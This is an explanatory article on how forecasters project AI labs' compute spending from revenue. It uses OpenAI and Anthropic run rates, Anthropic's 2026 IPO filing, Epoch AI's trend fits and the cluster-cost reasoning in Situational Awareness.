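# How AI lab revenue is used to forecast spending on AI compute

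## How does a lab's revenue become a compute budget?

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable AI models. Forecasters follow the finances of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, most closely because selling AI is nearly all these two labs do. The labs' biggest expense is compute, the computing power of the many specialized chips they need to train models and run them for customers. Forecasters often estimate how much compute a lab will buy by projecting its current revenue a few years forward and assuming it will spend some percentage of that revenue, possibly more than 100%, on compute.

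According to *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), a case study by the research institute Epoch AI, growth in compute has driven much of the improvement in AI so far, and keeping up the recent pace takes exponentially more capital. Forecasters of AI progress therefore want to know how much labs will spend on compute, and a forecast of what AI will be able to do in 2029 usually includes an implicit forecast of someone's budget.

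Forecasters start from revenue rather than compute budgets partly because labs and journalists often report revenue but seldom report compute spending. *AI Companies Documentation* (You, Croxton and colleagues, 2025) describes Epoch AI's database of leading labs, which at the time held 30 revenue reports and 11 reports of compute spending. Revenue is also evidence of demand, since people who keep paying for a model presumably find it useful. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) describes a loop in which better AI brings in more revenue, the revenue buys more compute, and the compute makes better AI. If that's right, an accurate revenue forecast provides much of what is needed to forecast compute. Revenue matters to lenders too. Someone who finances chips for a lab has to judge whether the lab will still be paying for them in five years, and Epoch AI argues that fast-growing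 sales make that easier to believe.

### Run rate, compute spending and cluster cost

Most revenue figures in the news are run rates. A run rate, or annualized revenue, is a company's recent revenue (usually one month's) scaled up to a full year, so a lab that took in $1 billion in March has a run rate of $12 billion. Some reports give annual recurring revenue, which leaves out one-off sales. Epoch AI writes in the notes to its company data that it expects the two to be similar for most AI companies.

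Recognized revenue is what a company books in its accounts for a period that has already ended. For a company that grows slowly, last year's recognized revenue is close to this month's run rate. Anthropic grew so quickly during 2025 that the two differed by a factor of two. It booked $4.59 billion for the year, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026), a summary of the company's filing for its stock-market listing, while Epoch AI puts its run rate at the end of the year at about $9 billion. Recognized revenue can also be converted into a run rate. Anthropic booked $16.96 billion for the third quarter of 2026, according to its amended filing, as reported in Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). Multiplying that by four gives a run rate of about $68 billion a year.

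Compute spending is what a lab pays in a given period to rent or run AI chips. Capital expenditure, or capex, is up-front spending on things that last for years, such as chips and buildings. Cluster cost is the capex for one large group of chips and its building and power supply.

The up-front cost of a data center is easy to confuse with yearly compute spending, and the difference is large. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a typical data center drawing one gigawatt of power (roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor) costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate. If the owner wants to recover the $38 billion over five years, that comes to $7.6 billion a year, or $8.5 billion with operating costs, before any interest or profit. (Five years is a simplification, since the building will outlast the chips.) A "$38 billion cluster" and "$8.5 billion a year of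 compute spending" can therefore describe the same machines, so comparing one lab's cluster cost with another's yearly spending gives an error of about a factor of four.

The up-front bill mostly lands on somebody other than the lab. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, divide the industry into hardware vendors, cloud providers that own data centers and rent out the capacity, and AI labs, and they name OpenAI and Anthropic as labs that buy cloud services and do not own large data centers. (Google and Meta are on both sides of the counter, and do not disclose what their AI research units earn, which is one reason the revenue method suits them badly.)

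Sometimes the chips' owner is a company created for a single deal. In one case that Epoch AI describes, investors committed to lend $34.5 billion to a new company that buys more than a gigawatt's worth of Google's AI chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. The lease payments repay the debt, so Anthropic can use the chips without raising the $34.5 billion itself, as long as it keeps up the payments.

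A lab itself pays a mixture of cloud fees, data center rent, equipment leases and energy bills, which are the costs Daily Sabah lists for Anthropic. This mixture may become more complicated, since Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that the company also plans data centers of its own. A lab that owns its machines pays the capex at the start, and its yearly compute cost is then depreciation (the purchase price spread over the machines' life) plus the cost of running them.

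### Research, training and serving

The budget has to cover three kinds of work. Research compute is used for experiments, most of which never become products. Training compute is used for the long run that produces a particular model. Inference compute, also called serving compute, is used to run finished models for users.

Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and training compute in 2024 and $1.8 billion on compute for serving its models. The estimate relied on press reports of documents that investors had seen that September, so the last quarter was a projection. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that the final training runs of OpenAI's released models made up 9.6% of the $5 billion. The equivalent shares were 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese labs that disclosed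 their R&D compute spending when they went public. These estimates cover only three companies and have wide error bars, but they are enough to conclude that the cost of training a famous model is a poor guide to the lab's budget.

Anthropic's proportions in 2026 look broadly similar. Its filing reports $8.95 billion in compute and infrastructure costs for the first half of the year. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) calculates from the filing that at most 27% of this went to serving paying customers, while at least $5.93 billion went to training, research and the company's own use of Claude. Anthropic runs all of its compute as one shared pool and does not disclose how it decides the split.

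A revenue forecast can at best give a lab's total compute budget. Forecasters have to assume separately how much of that budget goes into making better models. In AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to a scenario of very fast AI progress, the leading company ends up putting 35% of its compute into research experiments and 20% into generating artificial training data, with smaller shares for training runs and for outside customers.

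### The basic projection

The calculation takes four numbers. Today's revenue is the first, and the run rate is the natural choice for it. The growth factor is the number by which revenue multiplies in a year. The lead time is the delay between committing money to compute and having that compute in operation. The compute-to-revenue ratio is a lab's compute spending in a period divided by its revenue in the same period. Then:

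> revenue at delivery = today's revenue × (growth factor)^(lead time in years)
>
> compute spending at delivery = revenue at delivery × compute-to-revenue ratio

Labs often have to buy compute capacity before they know how much demand there will be. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) explains that a lab that buys too much erodes its margins, while one that buys too little cannot serve its customers, who may leave. A lab that orders chips for delivery in two years will pay for them out of its revenue at that time, so that is the revenue to project.

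A hypothetical lab has a revenue run rate of $10 billion. Its revenue triples every year, its compute takes two years to arrive, and it spends half its revenue on compute. By the time compute ordered today arrives, the lab's run rate will be $10 billion × 3 × 3 = $90 billion, and it will spend $45 billion a year on compute.

The invented lab is signing today for yearly bills of four and a half times its current revenue, because its revenue is tripling and the compute takes two years to arrive. Real labs do a milder version of this. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest compute deals would cost about $103 billion a year on average once delivered, more than twice its annualized revenue in the second quarter of 2026. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) concludes that Anthropic needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions to recoup the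 spending. If the growth doesn't come, Anthropic must still pay on contracts it cannot cancel, whether or not it uses the compute, as Muppidi and Hirsch (2026) note in *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement*.

Here is the invented lab again, with one input changed at a time.

| Case | Growth factor | Lead time | Ratio | Revenue at delivery | Compute spending per year |
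|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 3 | 2 years | 0.5 | $90B | $45B |
| Slower growth | 2 | 2 years | 0.5 | $40B | $20B |
| Faster growth | 4 | 2 years | 0.5 | $160B | $80B |
| Shorter lead time | 3 | 1 year | 0.5 | $30B | $15B |
| Longer lead time | 3 | 3 years | 0.5 | $270B | $135B |
| Lower ratio | 3 | 2 years | 0.25 | $90B | $22.5B |
| Higher ratio | 3 | 2 years | 1.0 | $90B | $90B |

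An error in the ratio changes the budget estimate proportionally, so doubling the ratio doubles the estimate. An error in the growth factor compounds over the lead time. Raising the factor from 2 to 4 quadruples the estimate with a two-year lead time and multiplies it by eight with a three-year lead time. This is the main reason forecasters who agree about a lab's present finances can disagree so much about its budget a few years out.

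The lead-time rows need some care. A longer lead time gives a bigger number only because the forecast is now for a later year, when the lab earns more. It doesn't mean that delays help. Suppose the lab orders $45 billion a year of compute for delivery in two years, and the delivery slips to three. If revenue somehow keeps tripling in the meantime, the lab will be earning $270 billion with compute that it sized for $90 billion, and its ratio will have dropped from a half to a sixth. (More likely it can't serve all those customers, and revenue comes in lower.)

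Something similar but milder seems to have happened at Anthropic. Tom's Hardware reports that the company's revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in the first quarter of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, and Anthropic links the rise to having bought capacity 12–18 months ahead. Its compute-to-revenue ratio therefore fell from 2.5 to about 0.5 in five quarters. The ratio depends largely on how actual demand compares with a guess made a year earlier, so it is a bit misleading to think of it as a policy that a lab chooses and sticks to.

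A forecaster can also use the wrong figure for today's revenue. If the invented lab's revenue has been tripling smoothly each year, a run rate of $10 billion corresponds to only about $6.1 billion of recognized revenue over the past twelve months. Putting that recognized revenue into the formula gives about $27 billion of compute spending, compared with $45 billion from the run rate.

### Where the rest of the money comes from

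Nothing in the formula keeps the ratio below 1. OpenAI made around $3.7 billion in revenue in 2024 and, adding up Epoch AI's estimates, spent about $6.8 billion on compute. Had every dollar from customers gone on chips, with nothing left for salaries, about $3.1 billion would still have had to come from somewhere else. For any lab in any period,

> compute spending = revenue used for compute + outside money

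where outside money means the sale of shares, loans, and whatever cash remains from earlier rounds of either.

The second term can be very large. Anthropic held about $132 billion in cash and readily accessible investments at the end of June 2026, according to Muppidi and Hirsch's reading of its filing. In November it proposed selling about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, which would raise $56 billion to $63 billion before fees, according to the preliminary prospectus in its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Some outside money comes from Amazon and Google, which sell Anthropic compute and are among its top shareholders.

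Lenders affect a lab's compute budget less directly. A loan that buys the machines shows up in the lab's own spending only later, as rent, but without the loan there may be no machines to rent. Anthropic announced a $50 billion infrastructure plan in November 2025, when its revenue run rate was under $9 billion. Epoch AI has identified nearly $50 billion of debt behind the plan, much of it arranged before revenue jumped in 2026. The lenders were betting on future sales and relying on other companies' credit. Broadcom, which benefits when more of these chips go into use, promised to cover part of the losses on most of the chip debt if Anthropic stops paying. The largest portion with that promise pays 5.75% interest, while the portion without it, which is also repaid last, pays 8.5%.

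Investors and lenders fund labs based on the revenue they expect, so a lab can spend far more than its sales while they are optimistic, but may have to cut spending back towards its sales when their expectations fall. Two labs with the same revenue run rate can have very different compute budgets, and a forecaster can't tell from revenue alone which lab has the larger one.

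## How fast has lab revenue grown, and how well is it measured?

According to You and Bye, the combined revenue run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic grew fifty-fold, from about $2.1 billion at the start of 2024 to about $105 billion by August 2026. They calculate that it grew 3.1-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annualized pace of 7.5-fold in the first months of 2026. The other labs that only develop models each had a run rate below $1 billion in You and Bye's most recent figures. China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

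The table below splits the series by lab where separate figures exist and continues it into autumn 2026. Two of the 2025 points come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Companies Data Hub* (2025), and the May 2026 figure comes from Lipschultz and Metz's *Anthropic revenue surges to over $11.5 billion in second quarter* (2026). OpenAI's September figure comes from 凤凰网's *OpenAI第三季度营收首次达100亿美元，环比增长近50%* (2026), which cites Bloomberg and the *Wall Street Journal*. Anthropic's last two figures come from its stock-market filing, as Ehsan reports in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (2026).

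| Date | OpenAI run rate | Anthropic run rate | Combined | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2024 | | | $2.1B | Press and company reports |
| Start of 2025 | $5B | $1B | $6.5B | Press and company reports |
| August 2025 | $13B | $5B | $18B | Press and company reports |
| End of 2025 | about $20B | about $9B | $30B | Press and company reports |
| End of March 2026 | | over $27B | about $55B | Press and company reports |
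| May 2026 | | over $47B | | Press |
| August 2026 | over $40B | $65B (end of July) | $105B | Press |
| 30 September 2026 | about $50B | about $71B | about $121B | Press (OpenAI), company filing (Anthropic) |
| 31 October 2026 | | about $81B | | Company filing |

Some figures in the table are calculated from others. The totals for August 2025 and September 2026 are sums of the two labs' figures. OpenAI's $20 billion is roughly the combined $30 billion minus Anthropic's share. Anthropic's figure for March 2026 is based on You and Bye's statement that its run rate more than tripled in the first quarter.

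### Checking run rates against the accounts

Outsiders had no accounts to compare with the run rates until 26 October 2026, when Anthropic submitted its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. A Form S-1 contains the prospectus that a company must publish before it sells shares to the public. Amendments in November added third-quarter results and the October run rate. Auditors check the yearly accounts in a prospectus, but usually not the quarterly ones. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, according to bdnews24.com's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026), so the company must now publish results every quarter.

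OpenAI has no public prospectus and has delayed its listing until 2027, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*. However, Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* reports that OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 became public through the journalist Ed Zitron and that the *Financial Times* verified them. The accounts show revenue of $13.07 billion.

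Anthropic's recognized revenue by quarter is shown below. The figures for the first and last quarters of 2025 come from subtracting the other quarters from the half-year and full-year totals in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*.

| Quarter | Recognized revenue | Growth on previous quarter | Revenue × 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | $0.37B | | $1.5B |
| Q2 2025 | $0.79B | about 110% | $3.1B |
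| Q3 2025 | $1.38B | 76% | $5.5B |
| Q4 2025 | $2.05B | 48% | $8.2B |
| Q1 2026 | $4.73B | about 130% | $18.9B |
| Q2 2026 | $11.56B | 144% | $46.2B |
| Q3 2026 | $16.96B | 47% | $67.8B |

Multiplying a quarter's revenue by four gives roughly the run rate in the middle of that quarter, which provides a check on the press figures. For Anthropic, the second quarter of 2026 comes to $46.2 billion a year, close to the reported May run rate of over $47 billion. The third quarter comes to $67.8 billion, between the $65 billion that the press reported for the end of July and the $71 billion in the filing for the end of September. The July run rate is 40% higher than the annualized second-quarter revenue, but the two figures are about eleven weeks apart, and revenue was growing fast enough to explain the gap.

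OpenAI's reported run rates match its booked revenue well in 2026 but less well in 2025. It brought in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $40 billion a year, which agrees with the run rate reported in August. 凤凰网 puts that quarter at about 2.6 times the same quarter of 2025, which implies revenue of about $3.8 billion then, or $15 billion a year, when the reported run rate was only $13 billion. The run rates also look low for the full year. If revenue grew smoothly between the run rates in the first table, OpenAI would have booked a little over $11 billion in 2025, but the audited figure is $13.07 billion. The reason isn't clear, though the press figures may have been some weeks old or may have left out one-off sales. The run rates imply that OpenAI's revenue more than tripled between August 2025 and August 2026, while the booked quarters imply that it rose to 2.6 times its earlier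 level.

The quarterly table also shows that Anthropic's growth has been uneven. It was growing 48% a quarter in late 2025, which compounds to about 4.8 times a year. By spring 2026 it was growing 144% a quarter, which compounds to 35 times a year, and by the third quarter its growth had returned to 48%. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expected growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter. The October figures support this so far. The run rate rose by $10 billion that month, after rising by about $6 billion in August and September combined.

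### What a run rate includes

Anthropic annualizes its revenue by multiplying the last 28 days of usage-based fees by 13, then adding one month of subscription fees multiplied by 12. This definition was originally a leak from an unnamed person in a Reuters column, which Willison (2026) quoted in May. The November amendment confirmed it.

Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from usage, so most of its run rate is an estimate based on the assumption that customers will keep using the models as much as they did over the past four weeks. No contract guarantees this. The five largest customers brought in about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, so a decision by one of them could noticeably change the run rate. Ehsan notes that nobody independent has verified the run rate and that holidays can make it swing. It can also include money from customers whom Anthropic later finds to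 be breaking its rules. Anthropic estimates that such customers provided 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*.

The two labs also account for sales through cloud platforms differently. When a business buys Claude through its Amazon, Google or Microsoft account, the cloud company bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes on the rest. Anthropic counts the customer's whole payment as revenue and the fee as a cost, whereas OpenAI counts only the part it receives, according to You and Bye. Sales through cloud platforms rose from 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 to 48% in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*.

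The distortion can be estimated roughly from Anthropic's fees to channel partners, a group that includes the cloud companies. These fees were $2.7 billion higher in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier. Subtracting the fees from first-half revenue of $16.29 billion leaves about $13.5 billion, a sixth less. The same reduction would lower the July run rate from $65 billion to about $54 billion, still well ahead of OpenAI. The fees affect growth less than the level of revenue. Anthropic's first-half revenue was 14 times that of a year earlier, and it would have been 12 or 13 times without the fees.

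### Leaks and loose dates

Some leaked revenue figures have been very accurate. The press reported Anthropic's first-quarter revenue as $4.8 billion, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, and the company's own figure was $4.73 billion. In August, Lipschultz and Metz reported preliminary second-quarter revenue of more than $11.5 billion, and Anthropic's filing gives $11.56 billion.

Other revenue figures are hard to use. On 29 September 2026, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion. Within about ten days, the *Financial Times* reported that it was nearing $50 billion in September, and Bloomberg reported that OpenAI expected to reach $70 billion by the end of the year, as Dina (2026) describes in *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’*. A year-end target may have reached the press as a current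 figure. The revenue booked for the quarter fits $50 billion much better, but forecasters didn't have that number in early October. Starting from $20 billion at the end of 2025, a run rate of $50 billion in September means growth of 3.4 times a year, while $70 billion means 5.3 times.

Press reports often give a revenue figure without an exact date, and when revenue is growing fast, a difference of a few weeks greatly changes the estimated growth rate. Anthropic reached $65 billion "by the end of July", which could mean any time that month. If it took seven months to get there from $9 billion, it was growing at about 30 times a year. If it took six and a half months, the rate was 38 times, and if the report was early and it took seven and a half, the rate was 24 times. You and Bye similarly warn against taking an apparent slowdown in their own series literally, because the dates and amounts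 are too uncertain. In that series, the combined run rate nearly doubled in the first quarter of 2026 and then took around four months to double again.

### Epoch AI's fits

In February 2026 Epoch AI fitted an exponential trend to each lab's run rates, starting when the lab first reported $1 billion. In these fits, OpenAI's revenue grew by a factor of 3.4 per year (90% confidence interval 3.3 to 3.6) and Anthropic's by a factor of 10 (8 to 12). R-squared, the share of the variation in the logarithm of revenue that the trend accounts for, was 0.99 for OpenAI and 0.98 for Anthropic.

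Anthropic's line covered only about a year, since its run rate was $1 billion at the start of 2025. Epoch AI also tried a line with one bend, which fit best with the bend in July 2025. After that point, Anthropic's revenue grew at 7x per year. Epoch AI compared the two versions using the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalizes extra parameters. The bent line was favored by a likelihood ratio of 7 to 1, which Epoch AI called weak evidence of a slowdown.

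Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic would overtake OpenAI in August 2026, when the straight lines cross at about $43 billion. Its 90% interval for the date ran from February 2026 to April 2027, and using the 7-times trend moved the estimate to December 2026. Epoch AI said that all these intervals reflect only statistical noise in the data and are not all-things-considered forecasts. In its newsletter, it called extrapolating recent trends an aggressive way to forecast revenue, partly because both labs expected to grow more slowly. OpenAI was reportedly budgeting for growth of about 2.2 times in 2026, and Anthropic for 4 times or less.

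### How the fits have done since

We can test the fits on data since February, which was not used to make them. The table projects each lab's run rate forward at the fitted growth rate, starting from the end of 2025, when it was about $20 billion for OpenAI and $9 billion for Anthropic.

| Lab and date | Fitted growth | With the bend | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, mid-August 2026 | $43B (3.4×) | | over $40B |
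| OpenAI, 30 September | $50B (3.4×) | | about $50B |
| Anthropic, end of July | $34B (10×) | $28B (7×) | $65B |
| Anthropic, 30 September | $51B (10×) | $39B (7×) | about $71B |
| Anthropic, 31 October | $61B (10×) | $46B (7×) | about $81B |

OpenAI's fit has been extremely accurate. Anthropic's was too low by a factor of almost two within seven months. The error was far outside the stated interval, since even growth of 12 times a year, the top of that interval, gives only $38 billion by the end of July. The two fits had R-squared values of 0.99 and 0.98, which did not indicate which lab's revenue would stay on trend.

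Anthropic's accounts, which Epoch AI did not have in February, confirm that the slowdown it had found was real. Quarterly growth fell from about 110% to 48% during 2025. Yet the forecast that allowed for the slowdown did worse than the one that ignored it, because growth then jumped to about 130%. The earlier revenue figures contained no sign of this jump. You and Bye suggest that it happened because coding agents became good enough, around the end of 2025, for many more people to pay for them.

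Anthropic's revenue run rate overtook OpenAI's around the end of March, when the two totaled about $55 billion and Anthropic's was over $27 billion. The date is near the early end of Epoch AI's interval, but the run rates crossed at less than $30 billion each rather than at $43 billion. If cloud sales were counted OpenAI's way, Anthropic would have taken the lead a few weeks later.

The trend lines were nevertheless more accurate than the labs' own expectations. The fourfold growth Anthropic expected would have brought its 2026 revenue to $18.4 billion, but it booked $33.24 billion in the first nine months. Its forecasts were low, or at least cautious, even two months ahead. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*, published around the start of June, reports that Anthropic had told investors its run rate would exceed $50 billion by the end of July. OpenAI's expected growth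 of 2.2 times, if it refers to the run rate, would have meant about $44 billion at the end of 2026, a level OpenAI passed in September.

The forecast that Anthropic's revenue would grow tenfold a year has become more accurate since the summer. The reported run rate was 1.9 times the forecast in July, 1.4 times in September and 1.3 times in October. If the run rate reaches $90 billion at the end of December, the forecast will have been exactly right for 2026 as a whole, even though it was only about half the reported run rate in July.

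### Why a close fit says little about next year

If a hypothetical lab's revenue quadruples in six months and then doubles in the next six, its growth slows from a pace of 16 times a year to 4 times a year. Fitting a single exponential to the 13 monthly figures gives growth of 8 times a year, with an R-squared of 0.97. The usual formula gives a 90% interval of 6.6 to 9.7 for that growth rate, which excludes the lab's current rate of 4.

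R-squared is high here because revenue rose eightfold, and any steeply rising line accounts for most of an increase that large. The line misses the curve in the data, which is small in comparison but matters most for the forecast. The interval is narrow because the formula assumes a single growth rate with random scatter around it. It doesn't allow for changes in that rate, such as those a future product, price war or chip shortage could cause.

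A longer series helps somewhat, because it is more likely to include changes in the growth rate. OpenAI's series goes back to 2023, when the company reached a run rate of $1 billion, and covers one large product launch and its aftermath. That may be why its trend line has stayed more accurate, but with only two labs to compare, the difference could just as easily be luck.

The error then compounds. If a forecaster assumes one yearly growth factor and the lab grows by another,

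> forecast ÷ actual revenue = (assumed factor ÷ actual factor)^(years ahead)

The table applies this to the rates in Epoch AI's analysis.

| Assumed factor | Actual factor | Error after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 | 3.3 | 1.1× | 1.2× | 1.3× |
| 3.4 | 2.2 | 1.5× | 2.4× | 3.7× |
| 10 | 7 | 1.4× | 2.0× | 2.9× |
| 12 | 8 | 1.5× | 2.3× | 3.4× |

The top row uses the two ends of Epoch AI's interval for OpenAI's growth rate, so it shows the error from statistical noise alone, which is only 30% after three years. The row below it uses the trend and OpenAI's own budget, which differ almost fourfold after three years. Most of the uncertainty in a long revenue forecast is therefore about which growth rate applies, and fitting a line to past revenue doesn't resolve it. *Situational Awareness* and AI 2027 both had to choose a rate by judgment.

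The choice of end month can affect a forecast as much as the choice of model. Anthropic's revenue grew at an annualized pace of about 30 times from the end of 2025 to the end of July 2026, but about 14 times when measured to the end of October. Over two years, the July rate would multiply revenue by about 900 and the October rate by about 200. Neither is a believable forecast, but a forecaster who projected the latest trend in August would have got an answer more than four times as high as one who waited until November.

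## How did Situational Awareness get from AI revenue to a trillion-dollar cluster?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, an essay on the coming decade of AI, in June 2024. In its chapter *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, he forecasts that a single training cluster will cost over $1 trillion by about 2030, and that total global AI investment could pass $1 trillion a year by 2027. He has since started an investment fund, and *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026) points out that his advocacy could move markets in favor of many of its trades.

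Situational Awareness forecasts the size of future clusters by extending a trend in training compute, then uses revenue to argue that companies will be willing to pay for them. An error in its revenue forecast would therefore leave the cluster sizes unchanged but weaken the reason to expect anyone to fund them.

### Two separate spending forecasts

Aschenbrenner estimates that the compute used for the largest training runs has been growing about tenfold every two years. He starts from the cluster that trained OpenAI's GPT-4, which finished training in August 2022, and extends the trend to 2030.

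| Year | H100-equivalents | Cost to build | Power | Comparable to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 (GPT-4) | ~10,000 | ~$500M | ~10 MW | 10,000 average homes |
| ~2024 | ~100,000 | billions | ~100 MW | 100,000 homes |
| ~2026 | ~1 million | tens of billions | ~1 GW | the Hoover Dam or a large nuclear reactor |
| ~2028 | ~10 million | hundreds of billions | ~10 GW | a small or medium US state |
| ~2030 | ~100 million | over $1T | ~100 GW | over 20% of US electricity production |

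These are up-front building costs. Aschenbrenner reaches the $500 million for GPT-4 in two ways. Renting 25,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips at $1 an hour each for two to three years would cost about $440 million to $660 million. Buying 10,000 H100s at $25,000 each would cost $250 million, and chips are about half the cost of a cluster, so the total would be about $500 million. He rejects the often-quoted figure of $100 million because it covers only a few months' rent, and nobody can rent one of the world's largest clusters for just three months.

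Situational Awareness projects that the cluster's computing power will grow 10,000-fold from 2022 to 2030 but its cost will grow only 2,000-fold, because chips will offer better value for money. Aschenbrenner says an improvement in value of about 35% a year would give the trillion-dollar figure. But over eight years, that rate would give a cost of about $450 billion, though he also expects the need to build new power plants to raise the cost. He calls these estimates back-of-the-envelope.

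His other table covers what the whole world invests in AI computing in a single year, including chips that serve customers.

| Year | Total AI investment that year | AI chips shipped (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | ~$150B | 5–10 million |
| ~2026 | ~$500B | tens of millions |
| ~2028 | ~$2T | ~100 million |
| ~2030 | ~$8T | many hundreds of millions |

The 2024 investment figure is an estimate from company accounts. Nvidia's data center sales were approaching $25 billion a quarter, or $100 billion a year, and close to half of data center spending goes on things other than chips. Aschenbrenner calls the doubling of investment each year his "best guess". He expects total investment to grow more slowly than the largest cluster because a few leading labs will probably concentrate more of the world's chips in their biggest machines. By his numbers, the largest cluster costs about 2%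 of a year's investment in 2024 and at least 12% in 2030.

The two tables shouldn't be added, since the yearly investment already includes the cluster's chips. The trillion dollars in 2027 is everyone's combined spending that year, while the trillion dollars in 2030 is the price of one cluster.

### From two data points to $100 billion

Press reports put OpenAI's annual revenue run rate at $1 billion in August 2023 and $2 billion in February 2024. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner treats this as doubling every six months and projects about $10 billion by late 2024 or early 2025. He then estimates that a big technology company such as Google, Microsoft or Meta will reach a $100 billion run rate from AI in mid-2026, by "very naively extrapolating" the same growth from $10 billion in early 2025.

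The growth rate comes from OpenAI, but the milestone is for a much larger company with a different business. The chapter's only estimate for such a company is that Microsoft had about $5 billion of extra revenue from AI.

The date is also earlier than the trend implies. If revenue doubles every six months from $2 billion at the end of February 2024, it reaches $10 billion in April 2025 and $100 billion at the end of 2026. Two data points aren't enough to tell whether growth is exponential or to measure its rate precisely. If the press reports were off by a month and revenue actually doubled in five or seven months, it would reach $100 billion in July 2026 or June 2027, respectively.

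Aschenbrenner uses Microsoft Office, which had around 350 million paid subscribers, to illustrate how AI revenue could reach $100 billion a year. If a third of them paid $100 a month for an AI add-on, it would bring in $140 billion a year, and a quarter would be enough for $100 billion. To be worth that price, the add-on would need to save an average worker only a few hours a month.

The example shows what a $100 billion business might look like, but it isn't evidence that people will sign up. Microsoft's Copilot add-on had over 30 million paid seats in July 2026, up from 20 million in April (Quartz, 2026). That is about 9% of the 350 million in the example, and even at $100 a month, those seats would bring in only about $36 billion a year. Aschenbrenner warned that revenue might lag because companies need time to fit AI into their work. He expected the delay to ease once AI models could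 work like a new colleague.

### What the $100 billion is supposed to unlock

A company with $100 billion of AI revenue couldn't pay for a trillion-dollar cluster from its sales, so the argument in Situational Awareness depends on how investors would respond. In 2024 the big technology companies had total revenue of roughly $100 billion to $300 billion each, so $100 billion from AI would make it their main source of growth. Aschenbrenner expects their growth forecasts to soar and share prices to follow, perhaps producing the first $10 trillion company. Each company would then be willing to invest many hundreds of billions of dollars, and he thinks the first corporate bond sale of that size would probably come around the same time.

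This step is a judgement based on the claim that every tenfold increase in AI investment has so far paid off, and the record for that was short. The GPT-4 cluster had cost about $500 million, and Microsoft and OpenAI were reportedly earning billions a year. The next cluster would cost billions and pay off only if their revenue stayed on course for $10 billion. Aschenbrenner expects investment to run ahead of revenue as long as the latest round of chips pays for itself.

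Situational Awareness gives no revenue forecast beyond $100 billion. It argues that employers pay white-collar workers tens of trillions of dollars a year, so AI that automated even a fraction of their work could earn enough to pay for the trillion-dollar cluster. If it didn't, the paper suggests, a government might fund the cluster for national security. The paper also argues that a cluster costing about $100 billion or less will probably be enough for artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which it means AI that can do the work of an AI researcher. Most of its case for AGI therefore doesn't depend on the trillion-dollar cluster being built.

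### The implied ratio of cluster cost to revenue

The essay doesn't state a ratio, and it gives most cluster costs only as ranges. The table assumes that the cost grows at a constant rate from $500 million in 2022 to $1 trillion in 2030, multiplying by about 6.7 every two years.

| Cluster | Cost on a smooth path | Revenue in the essay | Cost ÷ yearly revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $0.5B | $2B (OpenAI, February 2024) | 0.25 |
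| 2024 | $3.3B | $10B (OpenAI, early 2025) | 0.33 |
| 2026 | $22B | $100B (one big technology company, mid-2026) | 0.22 |
| 2028 | $150B | none given | 1.5 if revenue is still $100B |
| 2030 | $1T | none given | 10 if revenue is still $100B |

Up to 2026, the largest cluster costs between a fifth and a third of one year's revenue, which is easy to afford. Keeping the ratio at a quarter would take about $600 billion of revenue for the 2028 cluster and $4 trillion for the 2030 one. Fourfold yearly growth would exceed both figures, but it would give one company about $25 trillion of revenue in 2030, nearly as much as the US economy produced when the essay came out. Growth has to slow between 2026 and 2030, and whether the trillion-dollar cluster is affordable depends mostly on when it slows.

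A ratio far above 1 is possible because a cluster lasts for years and buyers can spread the cost. Labs have already made commitments on this scale. Anthropic has about $901 billion in spending commitments, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*, or 11 times its October run rate. OpenAI has committed to around $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), or 15 times its run rate. But these totals cover many years and sites, and about half of Anthropic's falls after 2030.

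### Past investment booms

Aschenbrenner compares $1 trillion a year with earlier periods of heavy spending.

| Episode | Size as given in the essay | Period covered |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project and Apollo program | 0.4% of GDP, about $100B today | Peak year |
| AI at $1T a year | About 3% of US GDP | One year |
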